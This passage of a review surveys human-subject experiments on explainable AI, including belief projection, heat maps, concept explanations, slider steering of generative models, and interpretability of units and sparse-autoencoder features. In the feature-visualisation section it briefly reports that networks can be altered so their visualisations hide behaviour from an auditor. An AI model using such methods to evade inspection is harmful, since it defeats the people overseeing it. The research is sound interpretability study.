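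Yang and colleagues argue that every explanation method contains a learner model, whether or not its developers realise it. LIME, for instance, explains a complicated model by fitting a weighted sum to its behaviour near one input. They treat LIME's learner as a function that measures how well the weighted sum matches the model there. This exposes a rarely examined assumption, but a measure of mathematical fit does not describe any particular person. The test of the approach is how well a learner model predicts how people respond to explanations.

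### Expecting the model to agree

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 631 online participants to predict how a standard image classifier would label photographs. They described the classifier as a robot that had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Each participant saw 150 photographs, of which the classifier had labelled 50 correctly and 100 incorrectly. For each one, they chose which of two labels the robot would give and received no feedback.

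Fifteen versions of the task combined different kinds of help. Some participants saw four example images, two from each category. The researchers chose these images by using a modified copy of the classifier to simulate the learner. It compared how well the photograph fitted each pair of examples, so a fit of 0.6 to one pair and 0.2 to the other gave the first pair's category a probability of 0.75. "Helpful" sets gave the robot's actual answer a probability above 0.8, while "random" sets covered the whole range of probabilities. Some participants also saw heat maps. The same teaching equation produces these maps if each way of masking the image is treated as a possible explanation.

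The researchers expected people to assume that the robot judged images as they did (belief projection). Someone who recognised every object and always made this assumption would predict all of the robot's correct answers and none of its errors. The table compares that extreme case with 76 participants who had no explanation and 66 who had both helpful examples and heat maps.

| | Pure projection | No explanation | Examples and heat maps |
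|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's correct answers predicted | 100% | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Robot's errors predicted | 0% | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All answers predicted | 33% | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Explanations made people better at predicting the robot's errors but somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers. The overall gain depends on the unusual mix of images, since the robot got two-thirds of them wrong. If it had got only 10% wrong, and people had kept the same success rates for its right and wrong answers, explanations would have lowered their overall accuracy from 80% to 75%. At those rates, explanations would have improved overall accuracy only if the robot was wrong on more than about 36% of images.

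Much of the change also seems to have come from participants expecting more mistakes overall. Without explanations, they chose the true label for 85% of the images the robot got right and 67% of those it got wrong. With explanations, those figures fell to 79% and 56%. The gap widened only from 18 to 23 percentage points, so participants became only somewhat better at telling which images would fool the robot.

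The heat maps accounted for this shift, improving predictions of errors and worsening predictions of correct answers across all the conditions. Adding examples made no reliable difference on average. Helpful examples worked better than random ones when the robot was right, but not reliably when it was wrong, and the modelled learner's predictions followed the same pattern. The learner model therefore failed on the cases where people most needed correcting. In a separate study, participants slightly preferred helpful sets to random ones and substantially preferred them to misleading ones.

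When categories were more familiar, people were better at predicting the robot's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence of projection. But people who simply expected a trained classifier to be accurate would behave the same way, since they too would choose the label they knew to be true. Separating the two accounts requires questions with no correct answer.

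In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants made economic decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. They received a bonus for close predictions. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Each participant's predictions also correlated with their own choices, which a general belief that AI is accurate cannot explain.

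He and colleagues represent a person's prediction as

ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × AI's departure from that average.

Suppose people invest 50 tokens on average and the AI invests 90. With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.25, a cautious person who would invest 30 expects the AI to invest 52, and a bold one who would invest 80 expects it to invest 72. Both underestimate the AI's investment, the cautious person by 38 tokens and the bold one by 18. The study found no evidence that experience with generative AI reduced this tendency, and the tendency was about as strong when participants predicted other people.

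Projection explains only some of what people assume about machines. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate how well AI performs relative to themselves, and expect its different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A person who can't identify a bird may therefore still expect the classifier to identify it, and a learner model that copies only the person's own judgement would not predict this.

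### Comparing a heat map with one's own explanation

The 2021 model used a neural network to represent the learner, and it only weakly predicted participants' answers. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) replaced the network with an explicit account of how people read heat maps. According to the theory, people start by expecting the AI to judge as they would, then compare its heat map with the one they would have drawn to justify each label. A close match makes that label more believable.

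For two possible labels, the theory gives each label c a weight of

P(c | image) × exp(−λ(1 − s)),

and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. P(c | image) is the person's expectation before seeing the map. The similarity s runs from 0, when the AI's map and the person's map highlight entirely different areas, to 1, when they have the same pattern. λ determines how strongly a mismatch counts, and is the only number the researchers fitted to the answers.

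Suppose a photograph contains a toaster and a quill, and a person thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI's answer is "toaster" and a 30% chance that it is "quill". The heat map has a similarity of 0.8 to the area they would mark for "quill" and 0.3 to the area they would mark for "toaster". With λ = 4, seeing the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises its probability from 30% to 76%.

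Yang and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and used 89 photographs, of which the AI had misclassified 59. One group of 41 people predicted the AI's labels without heat maps, and their answers supplied the starting expectations. Another 46 people predicted the labels with heat maps. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the areas they considered important for the true label or for the alternative. The theory combined the marked areas and starting expectations to predict the answers of the people who saw heat maps.

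Without heat maps, people chose the true label 73% of the time. Heat maps made people about 14 percentage points better at predicting the AI's errors and about 3 points worse at predicting its correct answers. The theory predicted changes of about +12 and −2 points without using information about which answers were wrong. It also accounted for cases where explanations misled people, which happened for 33 of the 89 images. Across images, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' success.

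The theory already includes other people's answers about the same images, so that correlation does not isolate the effect of the heat maps. The researchers tested this effect more directly by removing or replacing parts of the theory. They fitted each version to 88 images, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every image.

| Change to the theory | Increase in average squared error |
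|---|---|
| Ignore the heat map and keep the starting expectation | 0.014 |
| Compare maps by adding up pixel differences | 0.005 |
| Allow a closer match to count as weaker evidence | 0.015 |

All three changes made the predictions significantly worse, so the heat maps influenced people roughly as the theory describes. The evidence for the theory's finer details is weaker. The crude pixel comparison still achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over ignoring the map. The rule that allowed closer matches to count for less was also easy to outperform, because it treated a perfect match and a complete mismatch as equally good evidence. Outperforming it supports the idea that resemblance matters, but provides little evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

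The theory also conflicts with a suggestion Yang and colleagues had made a year earlier, that heat maps might reveal errors by showing that the AI was looking at something irrelevant to either label. In the 2022 theory, a map that resembles neither drawing gives both labels the same weight, so the person's expectation doesn't change. Testing people on such maps could show whether they also treat an odd explanation as a general sign of error.

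The theory predicts the average response to an image, so it cannot represent a person who sees the image differently. The researchers averaged the drawings and discarded those that departed too far from the consensus, reasoning that the people who drew them were probably not paying attention. This removed 95 of the 160 people who drew areas for the true label. Some of them may have been careless, but the rule would also exclude an attentive expert who looked for an unusual detail.

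### Beliefs as logical statements

Bayesian models describe beliefs by degree. Engineers who want systems to explain themselves often use logic instead, where a conclusion follows from what someone knows or does not. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, describe the recipient, whom they call the addressee, by a model Mₐ of how the system behaves and a set of beliefs Bₐ about the situation. An explanation X succeeds if

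Mₐ, Bₐ + X ⊨ T,

which means that T, the event to be explained, follows from what the addressee knows once X is added. A counterfactual explanation goes further and overwrites beliefs that were wrong.

Their case study concerns a processor that reports an error when a program stores a number at memory address 34. A developer who does not know why learns that this instruction needs an address divisible by four and that 34 leaves a remainder of two, which together imply the error. To produce such explanations, their method searches a written specification for rules that lead to the outcome being explained, keeps those that best fit the situation, and rewords them.

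The addressee appears in the definition but does not affect this search. The method uses the specification and the question, so a novice and a processor designer who asked the same question would get the same answer. The definition also assumes that people draw every conclusion their knowledge supports. According to the formula, someone who knows all the facts but has not put them together would need no explanation. Dominik and Drechsler did not test the explanations on people.

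The assumptions are more realistic when the recipient is a machine. *Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction* (Reinecke and Schupp, 2026) uses the same logical pattern for wind turbines that affect each other's output. One turbine needs to produce at least 6 units of power but produces only 4.76, because another turbine upwind reduces its wind speed by 30%. It calculates that it could meet its target if the reduction were at most 2/17, or about 12%, and sends this limit to the other turbine. The receiving turbine adopts the limit exactly and either finds a new setting or refuses. A person might forget, misread or doubt the limit, and a Bayesian model can at least represent this as a weaker change in belief.

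### Memory, attention and strategy

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) model forgetting and the different ways people use the same explanation, which the logical models and the Bayesian experiments leave out. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions from tables of five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. They then turned the students' strategies into small programs and fitted these to the answers of 335 online participants.

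The simulated person remembers earlier cases and gives more weight to those that are recent and similar to the current one. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much, and cases that have faded too far are ignored. The simulated person may also consider only some of the attributes.

The form of the explanation strongly affected which strategy fitted people best. When bars showed how far each attribute pushed the AI towards or away from an answer, all participants seemed to add up the bars, except those whose answers were best described as random. When the bars showed only how important each attribute was, 37–39% of sessions fitted a strategy of working out which way each attribute pushed and then adding up the effects. Another 22–35% fitted a strategy of ignoring the explanation. In 3–7%, participants seemed to look for patterns in the importance scores without considering the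 attributes' values.

These results count against Yang and colleagues' suggestion that developers using Bayesian Teaching could validate the learner model and the form of explanation separately, then recombine them without testing every combination. If people switch strategies when the display changes, a learner model that works for one display may fail for another.

*CoAX* gave higher probabilities to participants' actual answers than a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method or a small neural network did. Its advantage was smaller on a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The neural network did better on that score for the bars that showed direction (21.3 against 25.7). About 14% of participants were best described as answering at random. The researchers excluded 165 people who failed questions about the interface, so the model describes people who already understood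 the display.

In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the same three researchers extended the approach to people who choose between strategies by weighing likely accuracy against time. Their model is relevant to concept bottlenecks, whose last step is often a weighted sum. In the model, a sum is easy to judge when its parts agree. Contributions of +5 and +4 give the strongest possible evidence, 1, while +5 and −4 give only (5 − 4)/(5 + 4) ≈ 0.11, so the decision is slower and less reliable. In an experiment with 340 people, weights helped most with judging wine, and decision rules helped most with mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear. People also found rules harder to recall than to read. A user who can follow a weighted sum in principle, as Barbiero and colleagues require, may still struggle when its parts conflict or when the explanation is no longer visible.

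People can also fail to learn from an explanation before they start reasoning about it. *See What I Mean?* (2025) proposes that people must be able to make out an explanation and read it before they can interpret it, and that their interpretation depends on what they know about the subject. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) formally models a learner whose existing concepts determine what they take from a message. By contrast, the Bayesian experiments assumed that everyone received the same evidence from the same picture.

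### From pictures to named concepts

The closest application of a learner model to learned concepts comes from research on how people use language. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Bob, who has three friends: one with glasses and a hat, one with only glasses, and one with neither. If Bob tells Alice about "my friend with glasses", he could mean either of two friends, but Alice knows he would probably have mentioned the hat if he had meant the friend who wears one. Modelling her reasoning this way gives the friend with only glasses a probability of ¾, if "glasses" and "hat" are the only words available and all three friends are equally likely.

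In this theory, Bob chooses his words by the same formula as a Bayesian teacher. Teneggi and colleagues apply it to explanations made up of claims such as "no red wings". A listener sees only the claims and has to guess what a classifier predicted for an image. The researchers train a speaker to produce claims by ranking possible explanations according to

truth of the claims + α × probability that the listener guesses correctly.

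Suppose one explanation is entirely true but gives the listener a 30% chance of guessing correctly, while a second scores 0.8 for truth and gives a 90% chance. With α = 0, the listener's chance of guessing correctly doesn't count, so the first scores higher. With α = 1, the second scores higher, 1.7 to 1.3, even though some of its content is false or unhelpfully negative.

On images of birds, everyday objects and chest x-rays, the method adapted its explanations to simulated listeners with different vocabularies and preferences. In a study with people, it also helped participants guess the classifier's predictions more accurately. This is direct evidence that modelling the listener can make concept explanations more informative. It doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, because the method checks claims against the image rather than against what the classifier used. If a classifier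 recognised gulls from the sea in the background, the explanation "white head" could be true and help the listener guess the prediction, but still mislead them about how the classifier worked.

Researchers could also extend the heat-map theory to concepts by asking people which concepts they would cite for each label, instead of asking them to draw. Someone might cite "hump" and "long neck" for a camel, and "horns" and "udder" for a cow. An explanation listing "hump" and "sand" would share one of its two concepts with the camel list and none with the cow list, so it should favour "camel". Yang and colleagues think their framework could cover other kinds of data, but say this needs new experiments.

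Concept names add a source of error that these experiments did not measure. People can see which area of a photograph a heat map highlights, but they cannot tell from the name "hump" that a score may also respond to sand. If people project their own beliefs onto a model's answers, they may also read their own meanings into its concept names. This is plausible because participants in Marti and colleagues' study overestimated how many other people shared their concepts, although that study did not involve judgments about machines.

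Rawshan and colleagues suggest a simpler extension: having their simulated person treat concept scores like the columns of a table. This would let studies of concepts account for memory and differences in strategy. But a column such as a wine's alcohol content holds a measured quantity, and a simulated person who assumed that every concept score likewise measures what its name says would miss the misunderstandings that leakage can cause.

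## Experiments on recognising, steering and predicting learned features

People can show what they understand about a learned feature, even an unnamed one, by adjusting it to get a result they want or by picking out new images that will activate it. If they make up a name for it, researchers can check whether other people choose a similar one. In these experiments, participants work with the model's internal numbers, not only with a heat map or a list of reasons for one decision.

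### Steering a model towards a target

Marconato and colleagues imagine a person who changes the values of their own concepts and watches how the machine's numbers change. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already run the reverse experiment in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, where participants changed the machine's numbers and watched how the picture changed.

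The experiment used generative models, which turn a short list of numbers, z, into an item such as an image, g(z). A program picks two lists, z and z′, and displays the items they produce. The participant gets a slider for each number in z and moves the sliders until the first item matches the second. The goal is

d(g(z), g(z′)) ≤ ε,

where d is the share of the active pixels or points on which the two items disagree. Ross and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for simple shapes and curves, so participants needed 90% agreement, and at 0.25 for handwritten digits. The screen showed the current percentage throughout. Anyone who had tried for 30 seconds without success (45 for digits) could skip the question.

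The shapes came from dSprites, where each image has a shape, a size, a rotation and a horizontal and vertical position. Each curve combined a straight line with a sine wave, and five numbers determined it: slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase.

For each dataset, fifteen online workers tried three models and answered five questions about each. In the first model, the sliders controlled the true factors. The second was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each item into five numbers and rebuild the item from them. Nothing in its training makes any single number meaningful. The third, a variational autoencoder, adds a training penalty that tends to separate the factors. The table compares the workers' results with DCI, a disentanglement score that is 1 when each number corresponds to one true factor.

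| Dataset | Model | DCI | Targets matched | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

The disentanglement scores put the models in the same order as people's success rates did. This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, since each dataset had only three models and the researchers had chosen two of them as easy and hard extremes. The variational autoencoders are more informative because both scored 0.40, yet people found the one for curves almost as easy as the true factors and the one for shapes nearly as hard as the plain autoencoder.

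Ross and colleagues suggest that the kind of mixing made the difference. In the curve model, slope and height each had its own slider. In the shape model, two sliders moved the object diagonally, and a participant who was thinking aloud found this confusing and had to experiment. The participant worked out that both sliders moved the object but could not use them efficiently. Marconato and colleagues expected people to be able to follow a rotation of position coordinates, which is also a diagonal mixture. The participant's difficulty only hints that people may find such mixtures harder than the theory assumes, because it is one person's experience and the movement was also nonlinear.

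### Asking about one number at a time

Other participants did a more conventional test on the same models. They saw an item and had to say whether one hidden number was low, medium or high, so guessing would be right a third of the time. To help them, the screen showed either examples sorted into those three groups or rows of items in which only that number changed.

This test did not clearly separate the models. With sorted examples, participants did better with the true factors than with the autoencoder for shapes (75% against 61%), but worse for curves (65% against 81%). Their confidence and sense of understanding were almost the same for every model.

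The odd result for curves arose because the autoencoder's groups were easier to tell apart by eye than those based on the true factors. The autoencoder's "high" examples looked so alike, as did its "low" ones, that people could match a new curve to a group by its appearance. With the true factors, curves with a "low" phase were nearly indistinguishable from curves with a "high" one, because a sine wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as an unshifted one. One participant first formed hypotheses about what the numbers meant, then decided the hypotheses were irrelevant to the task. The test therefore measured how easily people could match pictures, and an incomprehensible model could score higher than a perfectly clear one.

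Matching a target with sliders is harder without understanding the autoencoder, but still possible. Participants who could make no sense of it moved one slider at a time and watched whether the agreement percentage went up. One said this took so little thought that one could hold a conversation at the same time. This method was slow, however, and the researchers recorded every movement, so they could measure how far participants were from the target and for how long, as well as whether they reached it.

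A model that can produce only a narrow range of items might also be easier to steer by luck. Ross and colleagues considered this and found that it could not explain the main results. People did best with the model that had the true factors, which offered the widest range because it could reproduce every curve exactly.

### Steering handwritten digits

Nobody knows the true factors behind handwritten digits, so disentanglement scores are not available for them. Ross and colleagues instead compared models by how well people could steer them. In a study with 105 online workers, each of whom used one model, people matched 38% of targets with a five-number autoencoder and 40% with the variational version. A model that also penalises statistical dependence between its numbers reached 62%. The best result, 73%, came from a model also trained on digit labels, so that one control selected the digit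 and the sliders changed its style.

The gap between the best and worst models was probably larger than these averages suggest, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed all seven questions. With ten numbers instead of five, 88% of participants passed at least one question for the label-trained model, compared with 42% for the autoencoder. The reported success rates were 71% and 35%, but they fall to about 62% and 15% if the excluded participants are counted as having matched nothing.

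Ten computer science students also worked with three of the digit models and could label the sliders while using them. Students using the five-number, label-trained model called its digit control "number", "digit" or "class", and several gave one of its sliders a name related to rotation or skew. Hardly anyone could name the autoencoder's sliders. In this case, the features that people named consistently were also the ones they could use.

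Steering has limited use for the concept models in earlier sections because it needs a model that produces something visible from its representation, and a classifier's concept scores produce a label or a grade. Ross and colleagues expect that the sliders for a model with many tens or hundreds of dimensions would overwhelm people, and they suggest letting users group or annotate them.

### Recognising what activates a unit

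For classifiers, researchers have mostly tested whether people can recognise the images that activate a unit, meaning a single neuron or channel in the network. Borowski and colleagues introduced the standard task in 2021. A participant sees some images that strongly activate a unit and some that barely activate it, then decides which of two new images activates it more. The study used GoogLeNet, an early image classifier, and compared two kinds of example images: photographs and feature visualisations, which a program makes by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation. Feature visualisations helped people, but no more than photographs did.

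Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to find out whether larger and more accurate models had become easier to understand. There were reasons to expect it. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a larger network has more units, so it might not need to use one unit for several unrelated things. They tested nine models:

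| What the comparison varied | Models |
|---|---|
| Depth and width | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Newer building blocks | ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B |
| Training on 400 million images instead of about one million | CLIP ResNet-50, CLIP ViT-B |
| Training to resist deliberately misleading changes to an image | Robust ResNet-50 |

The smallest model, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model and recruited at least 63 online workers per model, so that 30 people judged each unit. Each person completed 40 trials, which each showed nine strongly and nine weakly activating examples, and five easy trials that checked their attention. The full dataset has more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

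With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models, where guessing would give 50%. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. People did slightly worse on ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did not score higher on the more accurate models. With feature visualisations, people did worse on every model, and their scores tended to fall as the model's accuracy rose.

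These models are now small and old, so the study's results may not hold for today's larger ones. The results are still evidence against the idea that interpretability improves automatically as models get better at their task.

### Extreme examples and elimination

The 80% score may overstate how well people understood the units, because Zimmermann and colleagues had made the task as easy as they could by using the images in the whole dataset that activated the unit most and least. They repeated the experiment for two of the models with less extreme images. In the mildest change, the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than nearly every other image did. People's scores dropped sharply, and fell almost to chance when the examples were feature visualisations. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not reliably easy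 in the harder versions.

The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak with a smooth tail. This makes it unlikely that a unit behaves one way for the images that activate it most and another for the rest, a division that would make the harder version of the task unfair and support using the original. Images with similar activations can still have different things in them, however. The less extreme images also matter more to someone who wants to predict a model, because they are more common.

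People can also choose correctly by elimination. If the weakly activating examples are all pictures of corn and one of the two new images shows corn, the other must be the answer, whatever the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Without elimination, people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

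Colin and colleagues conclude that the raw scores can't be used to compare models. Zimmermann and colleagues had found 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines of 60% and 53.6% puts the transformer ahead, by about 26 points to 23. However, another common correction leaves the two models practically tied. It assumes that people who don't recognise the unit succeed at the baseline rate, and estimates how often people do recognise it. This gives (83 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6), or 56.9%, for the transformer. The control experiment is good evidence that elimination inflates the scores, but not that the transformer is easier to interpret.

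In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program simply choose the new image that looked most like the strongly activating examples. Its choices agreed fairly well with people's for units in early layers.

### Why feature visualisations can mislead

The near-chance scores with feature visualisations fit a mathematical result in *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). A feature visualisation shows roughly where a function is highest, and a second one can show where it is lowest. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone who knows both points and their values could predict the function's value for other inputs.

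Suppose, for example, that a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each input lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 1 and lowest when both are 0, whatever the weights. A unit with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore has the same visualisations as a unit with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. But if the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the activation is 0.9 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second. Nobody could tell from the visualisations whether this input would bring a unit close to its maximum or its minimum.

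Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same holds for neural networks in general, and for functions that only rise. However a person interprets the two extremes, their worst-case error is no smaller than if they always guessed the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. The visualisations are enough if the function is constant or a straight line with a single input. If someone knows that the function can change only slowly, they may also be able to tell which extreme a new input is closer to. All of these cases require knowing a good deal about the function beforehand.

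The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not show that feature visualisations usually mislead. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and people in the recognition experiments did learn something from the images. The researchers showed that the problem could occur in a working network by adding a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a feature visualisation. One unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they altered all the visualisations in the final layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another method made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer look nearly the same without any loss of accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor.

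Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified network. If the visualisation for "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualisations' activations were about as different from those of photographs of their own class as the activations of photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The check covered visualisations of final-layer units, which each stand for a known class, so it doesn't show how well the method works for units in earlier layers. The researchers recommend using feature visualisations to come up with ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and always alongside real images.

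### Pointing to newer features

Single units in a model often respond to several unrelated things, so recent studies have instead examined the features that sparse autoencoders extract from the model's activations. Colin and colleagues tested such features in six vision transformers. Two had been trained to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images and text.

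The researchers took 559 varied images and, for each model, found the three features that contributed most to its classification of each image. Participants saw a feature visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps showing where in each photograph it was active. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. This task used only one new image, so participants couldn't reach the answer by ruling out another image.

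The score for a click depends on the activation at that spot. A click at the image's average activation scores 50, one at the peak scores 100, and one at the lowest point scores 0. Suppose the average activation is higher than that of 70% of the pixels. A click on a pixel with a higher activation than 94% of the pixels covers 24 of the remaining 30 percentage points, so it scores 50 + 50 × 24/30 = 90.

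In the other task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A language model converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, and the researchers measured agreement between participants by how similar their lists were. The results come from 377 online participants across both tasks.

| Model | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
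|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labelled images, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the classifier of similar size, on both pointing and agreement. DINOv2 had the lowest scores on both, but participants were most confident with its features, which is a good reason not to rely on their own reports of understanding.

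Colin and colleagues argue that greater capability does not explain why the foundation models are less interpretable, because interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance. But six models are too few to rule out a trade-off. The correlations with image classification and with segmentation (marking out the objects in an image) were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, though none was significant. On a third task, grouping the parts of an object together, the correlations were close to zero.

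People did well on models whose features were active in a small area, such as an object part, and badly when the activity spread across the scene. The correlation between how concentrated the activity was and the pointing score was 0.91. Pointing suits small targets, but agreement between descriptions followed the same pattern (0.82), so the task alone is unlikely to explain the result. The scoring does not favour concentrated features either, because random clicks score lower as activity becomes more concentrated. In the example above, they would average about 40, not 50.

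Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among individual units and found none. Both results can be right, because the other comparison used averages for whole models, and the features and tasks also differed. It is still too early to treat concentrated activity as a way to produce interpretable features, although DINOv3, whose training encourages such concentration, did considerably better than DINOv2 at pointing.

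### Whether people choose the same names

An agreement score of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own, because descriptions of two different features will also overlap somewhat. Elisha and colleagues measured agreement between descriptions of the same concept and between descriptions of different concepts when they tested ConEx, their automatic method for finding concepts in a classifier, against two older methods, ACE and MCD. Their 58 participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted, along with five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated with examples. They chose the matching candidate, marked which candidates were recognisable, and described those in a word or two.

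| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58% | 34% | 72% |
| Concepts that people found recognisable | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

For the two older methods, two people's descriptions of the same concept were barely more similar than descriptions of different concepts from the same class. The gap was 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD, compared with 0.24 for ConEx. If people use nearly the same mix of words for "beak" and "wing" concepts, those words do little to distinguish them.

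People could also recognise a concept without being able to match it. Participants found MCD's concepts recognisable more often than ACE's, but matched them correctly much less often. Someone may be satisfied with describing a set of examples as "something furry", then find that three of the five candidates are furry.

ConEx had an advantage in this comparison because it starts from attributes that are already named in words, whereas the other two methods group image regions or internal activations. The results come from only five classes of everyday images, and the researchers were testing their own method. Participants could also select up to three candidates, so the chance level for matching was higher than one in five.

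The similarity scores rely on word vectors, which give similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. "Black" and "white" therefore count as fairly close, although they would lead people to opposite expectations. The scores also compare participants' words only with each other, so everyone could agree on "yellow beak" for a concept that also responds to yellow flowers if the examples happened to show birds.

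### From a name to a prediction

A small survey in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested naming a feature and predicting its activity separately. Sixteen people studied images that activated two sparse autoencoder features and wrote down what they thought each feature responded to. They then predicted how active each feature would be in different parts of new images, on a scale from 0 to 2.

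Most people gave the features the same names as a language model did, "branches" and "water", but they were much less successful at predicting the features' activity. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.51 for "branches" and 0.63 for "water", with wide differences between people. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

Six of the test images did not activate the feature at all. Seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these as inactive, and they tended to have written more detailed descriptions. This suggests that the short names were too broad. For example, if a feature responds only to open water with a visible horizon, someone who named it "water" will wrongly expect it to activate for a puddle. Two features and 16 people are too few to show how common this error is, but checking only whether participants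 agree on names would miss it.

For text, *C²R* (2026) had three annotators predict the activations of 30 features from a small language model, mainly to check whether another language model could replace them as judges. Samples this small can't show which kinds of feature people understand. Computed measures are not an obvious substitute, because when Chiaburu and colleagues compared several across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, most did not agree with one another.

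Researchers can also test a name on ordinary inputs, not only on the most strongly activating ones. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), online workers saw a proposed description of a neuron and selected the images that contained the described concept. The study covered 200 neurons in two models, with 90 images for each neuron and five methods of generating descriptions. Methods that used large language models did not do better than simpler ones. They sometimes produced very accurate and complex descriptions, but the quality varied more and was poor for some neurons.

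These workers only applied a word to images, and the researchers did the comparison, so the workers never had to understand the neuron. The design is a good test of whether a name is true across a range of inputs, but it doesn't test anything about the person who reads the name.

### What recognition leaves out

Someone who could predict a feature's activity perfectly might still be unable to predict the model's output. Suppose they know exactly when a "water" feature is active in a bird classifier. They would still need to know whether it makes the classifier more likely to answer "gull", less likely to answer "sparrow", or neither, and how it combines with hundreds of other features. Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered to the model's classification, but did not ask participants to predict that classification.

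The experiments by Yang and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's answers, but showed them example images and heat maps instead of named features. A direct test would show people an image with the names of its active features and ask them to predict the classifier's answer. It would also need a group that saw only the image, because people can often guess the answer without the features. The slider experiment comes closest to testing the whole path from representation to output, because people could see the output change as they worked, but it used models that draw simple pictures.

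The choice of participants can also affect the results. Most of the evidence comes from online workers looking at everyday photographs, and Colin and colleagues accepted only native English speakers. This is reasonable for features such as wheels and beaks. In medical images, though, online workers might each use different words for a grey smudge that every radiologist would call narrowing of the joint space. A low agreement score would then reflect the participants' vocabulary and not the feature. Agreement can also be misleadingly high, if workers all say "bone" for a feature whose exact extent matters to a specialist.

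Ross and colleagues found similar differences between models whether the participants were computer science students or online workers, which suggests that their task is not very sensitive to who takes part. But recognising a tilted digit requires no special knowledge. Radiologists and their patients might differ in which medical features they find easy to steer or name, and testing this would require participants from both groups.

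## Training concepts on people's labels and responses

The people in these experiments judged features that a model had already learned, but developers can also use evidence about people earlier, to influence which concepts a model learns. They need some such evidence, or a strong assumption in its place, because an interpretable representation and an incomprehensible one can fit the same data equally well.

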